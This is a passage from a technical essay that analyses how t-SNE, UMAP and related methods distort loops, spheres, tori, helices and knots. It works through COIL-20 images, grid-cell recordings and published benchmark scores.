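Damrich, Berens and Kobak also tested six sets of real cell data with known cycles. Distances within t-SNE and UMAP layouts did better on average than distances in the data but worse than spectral distances, and they failed completely on some datasets.

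### Two linked rings and a ring with a waist

The linked circles have 500 points each, and each circle passes through the centre of the other at right angles. Every point on one circle is 1 from the nearest point on the other. With $\sigma=0.25$ in 50 dimensions, that distance grows to 2.69, while two noisy copies of the same point are 2.5 apart, so the graph will contain many edges between the circles. Spectral distances and the t-SNE and UMAP layouts still gave the best scores. The layouts were sometimes poor when the noise was low, and a third output dimension helped UMAP a little, since linked rings cannot lie in a plane without crossing or breaking.

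The eyeglasses ring has two large arcs of radius 1, joined at the waist by two parallel straight pieces 0.7 apart. The benchmark only goes up to $\sigma=0.15$ here. At that noise level in 50 dimensions, two points from the same place are 1.5 apart, and two points facing each other across the waist are 1.66 apart. Their squared distances differ by 0.49 on average, with a scatter of at least 0.45, so ranking neighbours by distance barely separates the two sides of the waist, and false links cross it, as in the hourglass. Even at $\sigma=0.075$, effective resistance with 15 neighbours gave unstable scores. In two of three samples, a few displaced points formed a bridge across the waist, and one lens became a prominent loop of its own.

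UMAP failed on this shape for a different reason. With 15 neighbours and no noise, it left a gap in the ring. In the three-dimensional layout that Damrich, Berens and Kobak show, the most persistent loop took a shortcut at the waist, and the true ring was the second most persistent. Adjacent points are about 0.014 apart, so a point's links reach only about 0.1 along the curve. They are much too short to cross the waist, and they leave no break in the ring. Since the graph had neither fault, UMAP must have cut the ring while moving the points. More neighbours or more noise closed the gap, which fits the earlier finding that extra links across a possible cut increase the penalty for making it.

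These rings all came from formulas. To see what happens with a ring whose exact form nobody chose, researchers often use photographs.

### Twenty objects on a turntable

COIL-20, from the Columbia Object Image Library, contains 1,440 photographs of 20 objects. Each object was photographed on a turntable every 5 degrees through a full turn, giving 72 views. If each pixel is a coordinate, a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels is a point in 16,384-dimensional space. The last view is only 5 degrees from the first, so the views of each object should form a closed curve.

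Van der Maaten and Hinton used smaller versions of the photographs, with 1,024 pixels, reduced them to 30 dimensions with PCA, and ran t-SNE at perplexity 40. The photographs of many of the objects formed closed loops. t-SNE started from random positions, but these rings are very small, and by the earlier calculation such rings are the easiest to untangle.

Two groups of objects did not give clean loops. For objects that looked similar from the front and the back, t-SNE bent the loop so that the front and back views lay close together. The toy cars formed parallel "sausages", lined up by the direction the cars faced.

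### Objects that look alike from front and back

The doubled curve from the discussion of PCA initialisation, $(3\cos2\theta,\ 3\sin2\theta,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$, is a reasonable model of an object with a similar front and back. Its large terms repeat every half-turn, and only the small ones distinguish front from back. With 1,000 points, none of UMAP's links joined the two turns of this curve. With 72 points, adjacent views are 0.53 apart and opposite views are 2 apart, slightly closer than views four steps apart along the curve. Six of a view's 14 nearest neighbours are therefore on the opposite side of the object, so front and back are already joined in the graph that the layout stage receives.

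In *Graph Skeletonization of High-Dimensional Point Cloud Data via Topological Method*, Magee and Wang (2022) ran UMAP on photographs of 17 of the 20 objects and compared each loop with the output of their own method, which uses persistent homology to link the photographs directly in pixel space.

| Object | UMAP's picture | Links in the pixel space |
|---|---|---|
| Eight objects | matches the links | matches the picture |
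| 20 | a loop | the same loop with a link across it |
| 9, 12, 16 | a loop | an arc, or a loop only at some settings |
| 11, 14 | one loop | two or more loops |
| 2 | an open curve | a loop |
| 3, 18 | an arc | an arc |

Objects 11 and 14 are symmetrical. In object 11, views 16 and 54 are 190 degrees apart on the turntable, and their pixel distance, summed over all pixels, is 1,069. The same distance is 1,039 between views 17 and 55, 693 between the adjacent views 16 and 17, and 567 between the adjacent views 54 and 55. Views from opposite sides are thus less than twice as far apart as adjacent views. UMAP apparently folded the curve, winding it round twice and laying one turn on the other.

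The turntable went round only once, so the views of object 11 form one curve that passes close to itself, although Magee and Wang consider two loops the correct answer. The single drawn loop correctly shows that the object's front and back look alike, but an angle read from it could be wrong by half a turn.

An object may also look similar from only one pair of opposite directions. *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020) describes a COIL object whose views at 0 and 180 degrees are more alike than those at 90 and 270. Its ring should have a waist, like the eyeglasses. Object 20's ring also narrows this way. Views 44 and 70 are 1,330 apart in pixel space, while views 19 and 58, another pair across the loop, are 1,822 apart. UMAP's picture does not show this difference.

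### Rings that open and rings that merge

UMAP left object 2's ring open when it drew all the objects together but closed it when it drew object 2 alone, so the object's own photographs contain enough information to close the ring. t-SNE also breaks some rings in COIL-100, a larger collection of 100 objects. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023) suggests two causes: points that start far apart are hard to bring together, and many objects in one plot can block one another. A single object is an easier test. In *Isometric Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model for Dissimilarity Data* (2020), both t-SNE and UMAP drew the photographs of a toy duck as a circle.

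Objects 3 and 18 are harder to judge. Magee and Wang's links and UMAP both show them as arcs, so the gap may already be in the photographs, for example because the view changes sharply at one angle. But the two methods could also share a weakness that produces the gap.

Two comparisons favour UMAP over t-SNE on COIL-20. *Visualising energy landscapes through manifold learning* (2021) reports that UMAP kept more of the loops intact. *Self Organizing Nebulous Growths for Robust and Incremental Data Visualization* (2019) found that, for objects that were hard to separate, t-SNE produced arches and UMAP produced more circular shapes. Both are judgements by eye, and the number of neighbours could explain part of the difference. If the 72 views of an object formed an exact circle, t-SNE at perplexity 40 would give a view a quarter-turn away about 13% of the weight of an almost identical one. UMAP's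 default number of neighbours would link each view only to those within 35 degrees. A fair comparison would need neighbourhoods of similar size.

The toy cars' rings merge because a photograph of one car can resemble a photograph of another car facing the same way about as much as it resembles one of the same car turned a little further. Links then run between the cars as well as around each one, and t-SNE cannot keep the rings clearly apart. Magee and Wang's test provides little evidence about this problem because they first removed two toy cars and one of two medicine boxes so that every remaining object would be distinct.

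Anyone can check a suspicious gap in a COIL-20 plot by colouring the points by turntable angle. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* demonstrates a method that doesn't need a known angle. It uses persistent homology to find a loop in the original data, assigns each point an angle around that loop, and colours the t-SNE plot by this angle. In one example, t-SNE had split one object's points into two pieces, and the colours showed that both belonged to the same ring.

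## Tori and spheres, which no flat picture can show whole

Unlike a ring or a Swiss roll, a sphere or a torus cannot be mapped to the plane without tearing the surface or overlapping parts of it. t-SNE and UMAP usually tear it.

### Why a flat picture must tear or overlap

Start with a circle drawn on a line. Suppose a continuous map gives the point at angle $\theta$ the position $f(\theta)$, and compare opposite points:

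$$g(\theta)=f(\theta)-f(\theta+180°).$$

After half a turn, the two points have swapped places, so $g(\theta+180°)=-g(\theta)$. Since $g$ is continuous and changes sign, it must be zero at some angle. At that angle, two opposite points of the circle have the same position on the line, so the map is not one-to-one.

The same comparison works for a sphere drawn in the plane, except that $g(x)=f(x)-f(-x)$ is now a vector. Suppose this vector is never zero.

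1. Walk halfway round the equator. The arrow now points the opposite way, so it has made an odd number of half-turns.
2. The second half of the walk repeats the same rotation, because each arrow there is the reverse of the one on the opposite side. Over the whole equator the arrow makes an odd number of full turns, which cannot be zero.
3. Slide the circle up towards the north pole. The number of turns is always whole, and it cannot jump while the arrow changes smoothly and never vanishes.
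4. Close to the pole the circle is tiny, the arrow hardly moves, and the number of turns is zero.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the arrow must have zero length somewhere, which means two opposite points of the sphere share a position. This is the Borsuk–Ulam theorem.

Opposite points don't help with a torus, because a view from above separates every opposite pair. A small network can be used instead to show that no flat picture shows a torus whole. Its five points are (0,0), (1,2), (2,4), (3,1) and (4,3), where the coordinates are the two angles of the torus in fifths of a turn. Two links start at each point, one adding (1,2) and the other adding (2,−1), with 5 counting as 0. The ten links form a tilted square grid. None of them cross, and they join every pair of the five points exactly once.

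A continuous one-to-one map would carry this network into the plane without any crossings. By Euler's formula, the network would then divide the plane into $10-5+2=7$ regions. Each region would have at least three links on its border, for a total of at least 21 sides. Ten links with two sides each have only 20, so no such map exists.

Removing a single point from a sphere is enough to let the rest stretch out flat over the plane. A single cut around the tube turns a torus into a bent cylinder, which flattens into a ring-shaped band. The proofs concern whole surfaces, not finite samples. We can always place 2,000 distinct points at 2,000 distinct positions in the plane, but some neighbours will then be far apart, or some distant points close together.

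### Twenty points on a circle

Floryan and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, tested the smallest case, mapping a circle to a line. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes data through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds them. They trained it on 20 evenly spaced points, with a middle layer that held a single number. The network rebuilt all 20 points very well but put two neighbours at opposite ends of the line.

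When given 10,000 points from the full circle, the same network rebuilt the circle with a gap. The short arc between the two neighbours at the ends of the line had to connect those ends, so it ran back over all the other points. The network could then no longer distinguish points on the arc from the points they overlapped. The error on the training points did not reveal this problem.

Floryan and Graham also reduced the twenty points to one dimension with t-SNE at perplexity 5 and with five other methods. Every method mixed points from different parts of the circle. They attribute this purely to the circle's geometry and report that other settings did not help. But the circle only has to be cut once to fit on a line, since placing the points in order from 1 to 20 separates one pair of neighbours and mixes nothing. Random starting positions probably contributed to the mixing in t-SNE. They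 were still the default in scikit-learn in mid-2022, and points on a line cannot go around each other to get back into order.

### Why t-SNE tears when its loss seems to prefer overlap

t-SNE's loss penalises drawing neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. This suggests that it might fold a sphere flat to keep all the neighbours together. The usual starting layouts, from PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps, are already folded this way, showing the sphere from one side with its two hemispheres overlapping.

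But the asymmetry applies to one pair at a time, and the two kinds of damage affect very different numbers of pairs. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln(1+r_{ij}^2)+\ln Z.$$

For 2,000 points on a sphere at perplexity 30, we can draw each hemisphere as a disc. Tearing the sphere puts the discs side by side, while folding it puts one on top of the other and keeps the equator whole.

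- **Tearing** separates only the links that cross the equator. By the earlier formula for the bandwidth, these carry about 4% of the total weight. Because attraction grows only with the logarithm of distance, pulling them apart adds roughly 0.2 to the loss.
- **Folding** gives every point on the sphere a second set of close neighbours. This nearly doubles $Z$ and adds almost $\ln 2$, or about 0.7.

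The torn picture therefore has the lower loss, even though each cut link adds far more to the loss than each false neighbour does. These figures are rough, but the difference is large enough that some error would not reverse the result. UMAP's repulsion is weaker, but its penalty for an unlinked pair grows without limit as the two points approach each other, which also discourages stacked sheets.

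### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two common scores distinguish these errors. For each point $i$, take its $k$ nearest neighbours in the data and its $k$ nearest in the layout. Let $U_i$ be the points that are neighbours only in the layout, and $V_i$ the points that are neighbours only in the data. Let $\text{rank}(i,j)$ be the place of $j$ in the list of all points ordered by distance from $i$. Then

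$$T=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_i}\big(\text{rank}_{\text{data}}(i,j)-k\big),$$

$$C_{\text{ont}}=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in V_i}\big(\text{rank}_{\text{layout}}(i,j)-k\big).$$

Trustworthiness, $T$, falls when the layout shows false neighbours, and it falls more if those points are far apart in the data. Continuity, $C_{\text{ont}}$, falls when the layout separates true neighbours. Both are 1 for a perfect layout.

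The clock face shows how they behave. With $k=2$, and with ties settled in the layout's favour, the scores are:

| Layout of the twelve points | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Tear: a line from 1 to 12 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Fold: the clock squashed into a vertical line | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The tear barely lowers trustworthiness. At the cut, point 1 loses point 12 as a neighbour and gains point 3, which is also close to it in the original data. Continuity falls for both the tear and the fold, because the fold places distant points nearby and pushes true neighbours down the ranking.

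For large datasets, the score is about $1-fa$, where $f$ is the share of neighbours that are wrong and $a$ is how far down the full list those wrong neighbours rank on average, as a fraction of the list's length.

### A torn sphere with a nearly perfect score

In *EntroPath*, Rola (2026) compared twelve methods on a sphere of radius 1 and on a torus with $R=3$ and $r=1$. Each test used 2,000 points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 30 random seeds. The last column for each surface is the rank correlation between distances in the layout and distances along the surface.

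| Method | Sphere: trust. | Sphere: cont. | Sphere: distances | Torus: trust. | Torus: cont. | Torus: distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.68 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.93 |
| UMAP | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.68 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.93 |
| PCA | 0.848 | 0.988 | 0.76 | 0.976 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.856 | 0.987 | 0.75 | 0.959 | 0.977 | 0.96 |
| EntroPath | 0.904 | 0.977 | 0.76 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.97 |

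Rola reports that t-SNE and UMAP got the best trustworthiness scores on the sphere by tearing it into flat pieces, while PCA, EntroPath and most of the other methods produced a disc with one hemisphere hidden behind the other. EntroPath is Rola's own method, so a reader should be careful with results that favour it, but these scores favour its competitors.

PCA's trustworthiness score on the sphere was 0.85, close to the 0.83 expected if it folds one hemisphere onto the other. After such a fold, half of each point's neighbours in the picture come from the opposite hemisphere. A point at height $z$ lies over one at height $-z$, and a share $z^2$ of the sphere is closer to it than that second point is. All heights are equally common on a sphere, so this share averages one third, and the predicted trustworthiness is $1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=0.83$.

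The continuity of t-SNE and UMAP gives a rough idea of how much they cut. If the separated neighbours landed at random distances, $a$ would be about a half, and a continuity of 0.965 would mean that about 7% of neighbours were separated. A single cut round the equator would separate only 2–4% for a $k$ between 5 and 15. So the layouts probably contained more than one long cut, which fits Rola's description of them as fragmented.

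Every method scored well on the torus. The thin tube explains this better than Rola's account, which is that the torus is uniformly sampled and locally flat. A torus in three dimensions is curved, as the same paper notes elsewhere. Seen from above, the top of the tube covers the bottom, and the two are at most 2 units apart on a surface that is 8 units across. The calculation used for the sphere predicts a trustworthiness of about 0.97 when the top is flattened onto the bottom, and PCA scored 0.976. A layout can therefore flatten the tube completely, lose one of the torus's two angles, and still score close to 1.

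There is no simple formula for distances on the torus, so Rola used shortest paths through a graph with 15 neighbours per point, and warns that this favours methods built on a similar graph.

An average over all points, such as a trustworthiness of 0.995, also doesn't show where a layout has cut the surface. The blog post *When and How Dimensionality Reduction Fails* colours each point by the share of its nearest neighbours that the layout keeps. t-SNE split a noisy sphere of 2,000 points in ten dimensions into separate patches at perplexities of 5, 50 and 75, and the size of the patches depended heavily on the perplexity. The colours showed that t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods well inside the patches and poorly along their edges, where it had cut the sphere.

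### A third output dimension

The proofs don't apply in three dimensions, because spheres and tori both fit there, so any damage in a three-dimensional layout of either surface comes from the method or the sample. Floryan and Graham cite a theorem by Whitney that any smooth manifold of dimension $n$ fits into $2n$ dimensions, so four dimensions are enough for every surface.

*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* tested UMAP on 1,000 points from a sphere and 1,000 from a torus. A sphere has one void, the hollow inside it, and no lasting loops. A torus has one void, the inside of its tube, and two loops, one around the hole and one around the tube. With three output dimensions, UMAP broke up both surfaces. Persistent homology still found the sphere's void in the layout, but the torus was so badly broken that its void was gone. The loop around the torus's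 hole was still clear, but the other loop could not be told apart from accidental ones.

Using five or ten output dimensions did not repair the torus. Neither did adding noise or using more neighbours, although these changes had closed the gap in the eyeglasses ring. The neighbour graph is probably not the cause. The torus had a tube of radius 1, and a point's 15 nearest neighbours lie within about 0.6, too close for the graph to connect points across the inside of the tube or the hole. Damrich, Berens and Kobak suspect that the cause is UMAP's general tendency to fragment manifolds, and perhaps the heavy tail of its layout similarity.

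The comparison with the sphere is not quite fair, because the torus has about six times the area and would need some 6,300 points for the same density. All the methods in the benchmark did better with more points on the torus. The experiment therefore shows that a third dimension does not guarantee an intact surface, but not that UMAP would fail on every well-sampled torus. There is no matching test for t-SNE because the benchmark used openTSNE, which offers at most two dimensions.

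### Drawing the points on a torus

umap-learn can also replace the plane with another surface. The user supplies a function that gives the distance between two layout positions, along with its gradient. For a torus, each position is a pair of angles, and the function measures the difference in each angle the short way round:

$$r=\sqrt{\delta(u_1,u_2)^2+\delta(v_1,v_2)^2},\qquad \delta(a,b)=\min(|a-b|,\ 2\pi-|a-b|).$$

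A point that leaves the square on the right comes back on the left. A torus can in principle lie flat on this surface without tearing or folding.

The drawback is that the user chooses the shape in advance, so the result drawn in three dimensions looks like a doughnut whatever the data. The software's manual demonstrates the option on images of handwritten digits, which are not known to form a torus. Even if the points cover the whole surface, that is weak evidence that the data form a torus, because the surface has a fixed size and repulsion can spread an ordinary flat sheet until its opposite edges meet.

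The earlier test for a tear, counting links, can still tell these cases apart. A sheet that has merely spread out has a seam with points close together on both sides and almost no links across it, while a well-drawn torus has no such seam. A user also learns more by comparing the number of separated neighbours on a plane, a sphere and a torus than by looking only at the torus. But a flat sheet fits on all three without damage, so the seam test is still necessary.

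### The torus in grid cells

Neuroscientists faced a real version of this problem with grid cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of the places in a hexagonal pattern. Because the pattern repeats, the combined activity of many cells should show where the animal is within one tile of the pattern, but not which tile it is in. Leaving a tile on one side is the same as entering it on the opposite side, so the activity should form a torus.

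Richard Gardner and colleagues reported such a torus in recordings from rats (*Nature*, 2022). Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, repeated the analysis for a rat in a square enclosure, with about 150 cells and 15,000 time bins. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, describe the steps: smooth and standardise the firing rates, reduce them to six dimensions with PCA, select 1,200 points, and compute persistent cohomology. This method is closely related to persistent homology, but also assigns each point an angle around each loop.

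Six principal components are a natural choice because a hexagonal pattern is roughly the sum of three plane waves at 60 degrees to one another, and each wave contributes a cosine and a sine. PCA is a projection, so it also cannot tear the torus.

Ivshina and colleagues used UMAP only for the picture, reducing the PCA output to three dimensions with 5,000 neighbours per point. In a dataset of 15,000 points, that would link each point to a third of the others. A neighbourhood that large is a sensible way to avoid the breaks UMAP made in the artificial torus with 15 neighbours, but someone who did not expect a torus would be unlikely to choose it. The paper's claim of a torus rests on the cohomology, which found one connected piece, two loops and one void without using the UMAP layout.

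Those counts do not quite prove that the shape is a torus, because a sphere with two circles attached, the "Mickey Mouse" of the title, also has one piece, two loops and one void. Ivshina and colleagues therefore computed the cup-length, which depends on how the loops combine and is 2 for the torus but 1 for the Mickey Mouse shape. Every point gets two angles, one for each loop. On a torus the two angles vary independently, so together they cover the whole surface. On the Mickey Mouse shape, the first angle changes only along one circle and the second only along the other, so the pair never covers a surface.

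In initial tests on artificial data, the program separated the two shapes. On a torus with $R=5$ and $r=2$, it succeeded in every trial with noise up to 0.2. At noise of 0.3, it failed in all five trials with 150 landmarks (the sampled points used for the computation) but succeeded in four of five with 250.

On the rat data, the program found a cup-length of 2 in 17 of 27 recordings, which covered several groups of cells in different conditions, including sleep. Gardner and colleagues had counted loops and voids and found 24 of the 27 consistent with a torus. Of the ten without a cup-length of 2, two had the right number of loops and voids, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had closed up, so the two features never existed at the same scale. In the other eight, the diagrams were noisy. Ivshina and colleagues suggest too few cells, mixed cell types or their own subsampling as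 possible causes. Since the program also missed a true torus when noise was high and landmarks were few, the ten failures are weak evidence against a torus, and the 17 successes are stronger evidence for one.

The one remaining alternative to a torus is a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside. The program counts modulo 2, which gives both surfaces two loops, one void and a cup-length of 2. The theorem that Ivshina and colleagues rely on rules out the Klein bottle by assumption. Counting modulo an odd prime would rule it out from the data, because a Klein bottle then has only one loop and no void.

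The rat's position in the enclosure allows a check that no layout can provide. Sansford and colleagues measured shortest paths through the neural data and compared them with three kinds of distance between the rat's locations: straight lines across the enclosure, straight lines within one rhombus-shaped tile, and shortest paths that can leave the tile by one edge and return by the opposite one. The third gave clearly the best linear fit. The check is not fully independent, because the shape of the tile came from the neural data. But the second and third comparisons use the same tile and differ only in whether its opposite edges are joined, and joining them makes the tile a torus.

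## Helices, knots and linked rings

An ant walking along a wire bent into a helix finds a line with two ends. If the ends are joined, the ant finds a circle, however tangled the wire is. The curve's own shape is what the ant can discover without leaving the wire. Everything else, such as the number of coils or whether the wire is knotted, depends on how the curve lies in space.

| Curve | Its own shape | Facts about its position |
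|---|---|---|
| Open helix | a line segment | radius, spacing and number of turns |
| Helix closed around a torus | a circle | number of coils |
| Trefoil, the simplest knot | a circle | the knot |
| Two linked rings | two circles | the link |

t-SNE and UMAP work from short distances, so at their best they recover the middle column and lose the right-hand one.

### A helix with the graph of a straight line

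*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) uses the helix $(\sin 5x, \cos 5x, x)$ as a test case and notes that it is equivalent to a closed interval. Each point on the helix has a different position along the axis, so a single number is enough to locate it.

In a longer example, 1,000 points are evenly spaced along five turns of the helix $(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ 0.1t)$, with adjacent points 0.032 apart. With UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, each point away from the ends is linked to the seven points on either side. The straight-line distance to the seventh point is only 0.2% shorter than the distance along the curve, so the graph is practically the same as for 1,000 points on a straight line, and a layout computed from that graph alone cannot show which of the two shapes the points came from.

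The best layout is therefore an arc with the points in order along it. This layout doesn't show the helix's period, because two points exactly one turn apart are 200 steps apart along the arc and nothing marks them as related. UMAP usually starts a chain as a parabola-shaped arc, which makes this layout easy to reach.

PCA, by contrast, projects the same helix nearly side-on, as a spring with five loops, because the variance along the axis is 0.82, compared with 0.5 in each of the other two directions. If the rise per radian falls from 0.1 to below about 0.08, the axis becomes the direction of least variance. PCA then projects along the axis, which lays the turns on top of one another in a near-circle. A t-SNE run that starts from either projection has to untangle the curve first, and may not succeed.

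The layout can still help to find the period, because it puts the points in order. The distance in the data between points $\Delta$ radians apart is

$$d(\Delta)=\sqrt{4\sin^2(\Delta/2)+0.01\,\Delta^2}.$$

The straight-line distance between two points on the helix rises to 2.02 when they are half a turn apart, falls to 0.63 at a full turn, and then rises again. Anyone looking for a period, for example in a language model's representation of numbers, can order the points by their position along the curve in the layout and then look for such dips in the original distances.

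### When the turns join up

The nearest point on the next turn is about 0.63 away, and 40 points on the same turn are closer, so UMAP's default n_neighbors creates no false links between turns. At n_neighbors = 50, each point in the middle of the helix has 49 links, nine of them to other turns. Points at the ends start to link to the next turn sooner, at n_neighbors = 22, because all their near neighbours lie on one side.

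But these links are very weak in UMAP. At n_neighbors = 50, each has a weight of about 0.0005 after the union, so a run of 500 rounds would use it less than once on average. In t-SNE at perplexity 30, the closest point on the next turn has about 1% of the weight of an adjacent point, and the other turns together receive about 2% of a point's weight.

Squeezing the helix makes a much larger difference. The table keeps five turns and 1,000 points and changes only the rise per radian.

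| Rise per radian | Distance to the next turn | Closer points on the same turn | t-SNE weight on other turns, perplexity 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 82 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 20 | 15% |
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 10 | 36% |

The percentages are for a point on the middle turn, which has other turns on both sides.

The rough estimate used for the torn sphere also suggests when t-SNE will stop unrolling the helix. Drawing the helix as an arc stretches all the links between turns, which adds about 0.1 to the loss at a rise of 0.1, about 1 at 0.05 and about 2.5 at 0.025. Stacking all five turns into a single ring avoids this stretching, but it gives every point five times as many close neighbours, and the added repulsion raises the loss by as much as $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. The arc should therefore have a much lower loss than the ring at a rise of 0.1 and a higher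 one at 0.025. The outcome at 0.05 is unclear, because laying the turns side by side may add less to the loss than stacking them.

At the tightest spacing, the graph resembles the wall of a short cylinder more than a wire. That wall flattens into a ring-shaped band. If the band keeps its width, the turns lie side by side in a spiral, but UMAP tends to shrink bands to thin lines, which would merge the turns. One trip round the ring would then correspond to one period of the helix, but the order of the turns would be lost. A ring can therefore be a helix whose turns have merged, and colouring the points by their position along the helix would reveal this.

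### Published tests on a helix and a spiral

In *DR-SNE*, Kazanskii (2026) ran six methods on an unevenly sampled helix. t-SNE and UMAP broke the helix into several separate segments, but trustworthiness again barely reflected the tearing. They scored 0.996 and 0.999, while DensMAP, a version of UMAP that also tries to preserve density, scored only 0.986 even though it kept the curve more coherent.

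The breaks Kazanskii found are more likely to have come from the layout stage, as with the straight line that t-SNE cut, than from the uneven sampling. Uneven sampling could have caused false links, but those would pull turns together. For example, if the points on a sparse stretch of our helix were five times as far apart, the next turn would be only about four steps away, and UMAP's default setting would link the two turns. Kazanskii's settings may also have contributed to the breaks, because they were chosen to preserve local crowding as well as possible while keeping trustworthiness above a fixed minimum. Even so, the correlation between crowding in the data and in the layout was only 0.48 for t-SNE and 0.37 for UMAP, compared with 0.97 for DensMAP.

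A flat spiral is also intrinsically a line segment. Roy (2021), in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, reduced one to a single dimension and plotted each point's new position against its angle along the spiral. A perfect result would be a continuous curve that only rises or only falls. t-SNE and UMAP gave curves with jumps at every setting tried. One output dimension is enough to represent a spiral, but it makes a good result harder to get, as it did for the twenty points on a circle.

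### A helix closed around a torus

If a helix winds around the tube of a torus until it meets its own start, it has no ends:

$$\big((R+r\cos N\theta)\cos\theta,\ (R+r\cos N\theta)\sin\theta,\ r\sin N\theta\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of coils. The angle $\theta$ runs once from 0 to $2\pi$ and determines every point, so the curve is intrinsically a circle.

Lee, Peluffo-Ordóñez and Verleysen (2014), in *Multiscale stochastic neighbor embedding*, tested such a curve with 30 coils and 3,000 points. They ran t-SNE at perplexity 32 and scored each layout by the average share $Q$ of each point's $K$ nearest neighbours that it kept. They rescaled this share so that a random layout scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1,

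$$R_{NX}(K)=\frac{(n-1)\,Q(K)-K}{n-1-K},$$

and then averaged over all $K$, giving small neighbourhoods more weight. As a percentage, t-SNE scored 72.1, its predecessor SNE scored 64.2, and classical multidimensional scaling, which gives the same picture as PCA, scored 66.8. The best score was 74.4, for their own method.

This score takes neighbours from straight-line distances, so it measures position in space. A plain ring with all the points in order would score below the maximum once $K$ is large enough to include points on the next coil, because those points are 100 steps away along the curve and so are not neighbours on the ring. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a method came closer to the circle.

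The coils may also have been too close for t-SNE to separate. Lee and colleagues do not give the radii, but snedata's *helix*, a ready-made dataset modelled on theirs, uses $R=2$ and $r=1$. With those radii, 30 coils and 3,000 points, the next coil is about ten steps away on the outside of the torus but only about three on the inside. The bandwidth at perplexity 32 would be nearly eight steps if there were no other coils, so t-SNE must give much of the weight to points on neighbouring coils. snedata's default of eight coils is an easier test because, with 1,000 points, the next coil is about 15 steps away even on the inside, which is far enough for UMAP's default number of neighbours.

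*Multi-Scale Geometric Autoencoder* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tests on a toroidal helix, but scores layouts against distances along a neighbour graph. That is the better standard for judging how well a layout preserves the curve's own shape, as long as the graph does not link one coil to the next.

*Parzen Window Approximation on Riemannian Manifold* (2020) tested layouts of the Laplacian eigenmap type, which UMAP starts from. It compared seven rules for setting the bandwidth on 2,095 points from a toroidal helix. Two rules gave a smooth circle, two narrower fixed bandwidths left small curls, and three adaptive rules gave a smooth circle with a knot in it. UMAP's starting layout may therefore already contain curls or knots, even when the curve is closed.

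A smooth circle is weaker evidence than it seems that the method followed the wire. A graph that links many coils looks like a thick ring, and its slowest waves also go once around the hole. Since $\theta$ increases steadily along the wire, the points come out in nearly the same order whether the method followed the wire or skipped from coil to coil. An open helix is a stricter test because merging its turns puts points from different parts of the curve in the same place.

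### The trefoil

A common formula for the trefoil is

$$K(\theta)=(\sin\theta+2\sin2\theta,\ \cos\theta-2\cos2\theta,\ -\sin3\theta).$$

Seen from above, the curve winds twice around its centre and crosses itself at three places. At each crossing, one strand passes 1.45 above the other, and the shortest distance between them is about 1.2.

Distill's t-SNE runs on a trefoil knot gave either a circle or a broken curve at perplexity 2, but their plots matched each other at perplexity 50. The Distill article notes that the circle "at least preserves the intrinsic topology", meaning the curve's own shape.

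Pictures that match between runs do not necessarily show that shape better. If the knot has 150 points, the other strand near a crossing is about five steps away, while perplexity 50 corresponds to a bandwidth of about twelve steps on a lone curve. The graph therefore links the two strands, and these false links help determine where each strand lies. More links make the result more repeatable whether or not they follow the curve.

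In *Understanding UMAP*, Coenen and Pearce (2019) extended Distill's approach to UMAP with a collection of toy datasets. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP perform very similarly on these datasets, with one notable exception, a tight cluster inside a wide one. Roy took a trefoil and two linked circles from the same demonstrations and likewise found that both methods drew the trefoil as one large circle and the linked circles as two separate ones.

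Li and Zhang got a different result in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors*. Standard UMAP kept their trefoil largely connected but squeezed separate strands together until some overlapped. They call this "structural collapse" and attribute it to the neighbour graph where the curve bends sharply. False links between strands near the crossings would have the same effect, and the strands can be close enough to create such links with the 10 to 20 neighbours they used. With 150 points and 15 neighbours, a point where the strands are closest would have four of its 14 links to the other strand.

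Their improved version kept the trefoil's overall shape, which they count as a success. But a flat picture that keeps the trefoil's shape in space has at least three crossings, so it also places separate strands on top of each other, while a plain ring has none. The collapsed picture is poor by either standard, since it shows neither the ring nor a clear view of the knot.

The starting layout may explain part of the improvement. Li and Zhang's method starts from PCA, which shows this trefoil from above because the variance is 2.5 in each horizontal direction and 0.5 in the vertical. The layout therefore starts with the three crossings and winds twice around its centre. Small steps are unlikely to undo this, as with the doubled curve discussed earlier. Laplacian eigenmaps would give a plain ring as the starting layout if the graph had no false links. Running both versions of UMAP from both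 starting layouts would show how much of the difference comes from the curvature correction.

### Two linked rings

This test usually uses two linked rings, arranged like the circles in the noise experiments. In the Distill article, low perplexities gave two completely separate loops, while high ones showed "a kind of global connectivity".

This change follows from the geometry. For every point on one ring, the nearest point on the other ring is the one at the first ring's centre, at a distance of 1. About a third of the points on its own ring are closer than that. With 100 points per ring, each point has 32 closer neighbours on its own ring, so UMAP at its default setting builds a graph of two unconnected circles. At perplexity 50, t-SNE also gives weight to the other ring, about 12% for a point a quarter-turn away from the other ring's centre.

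These links show only that the rings are close, since two rings that lie near each other without passing through one another can also produce them.

### Is a plain ring the wrong answer?

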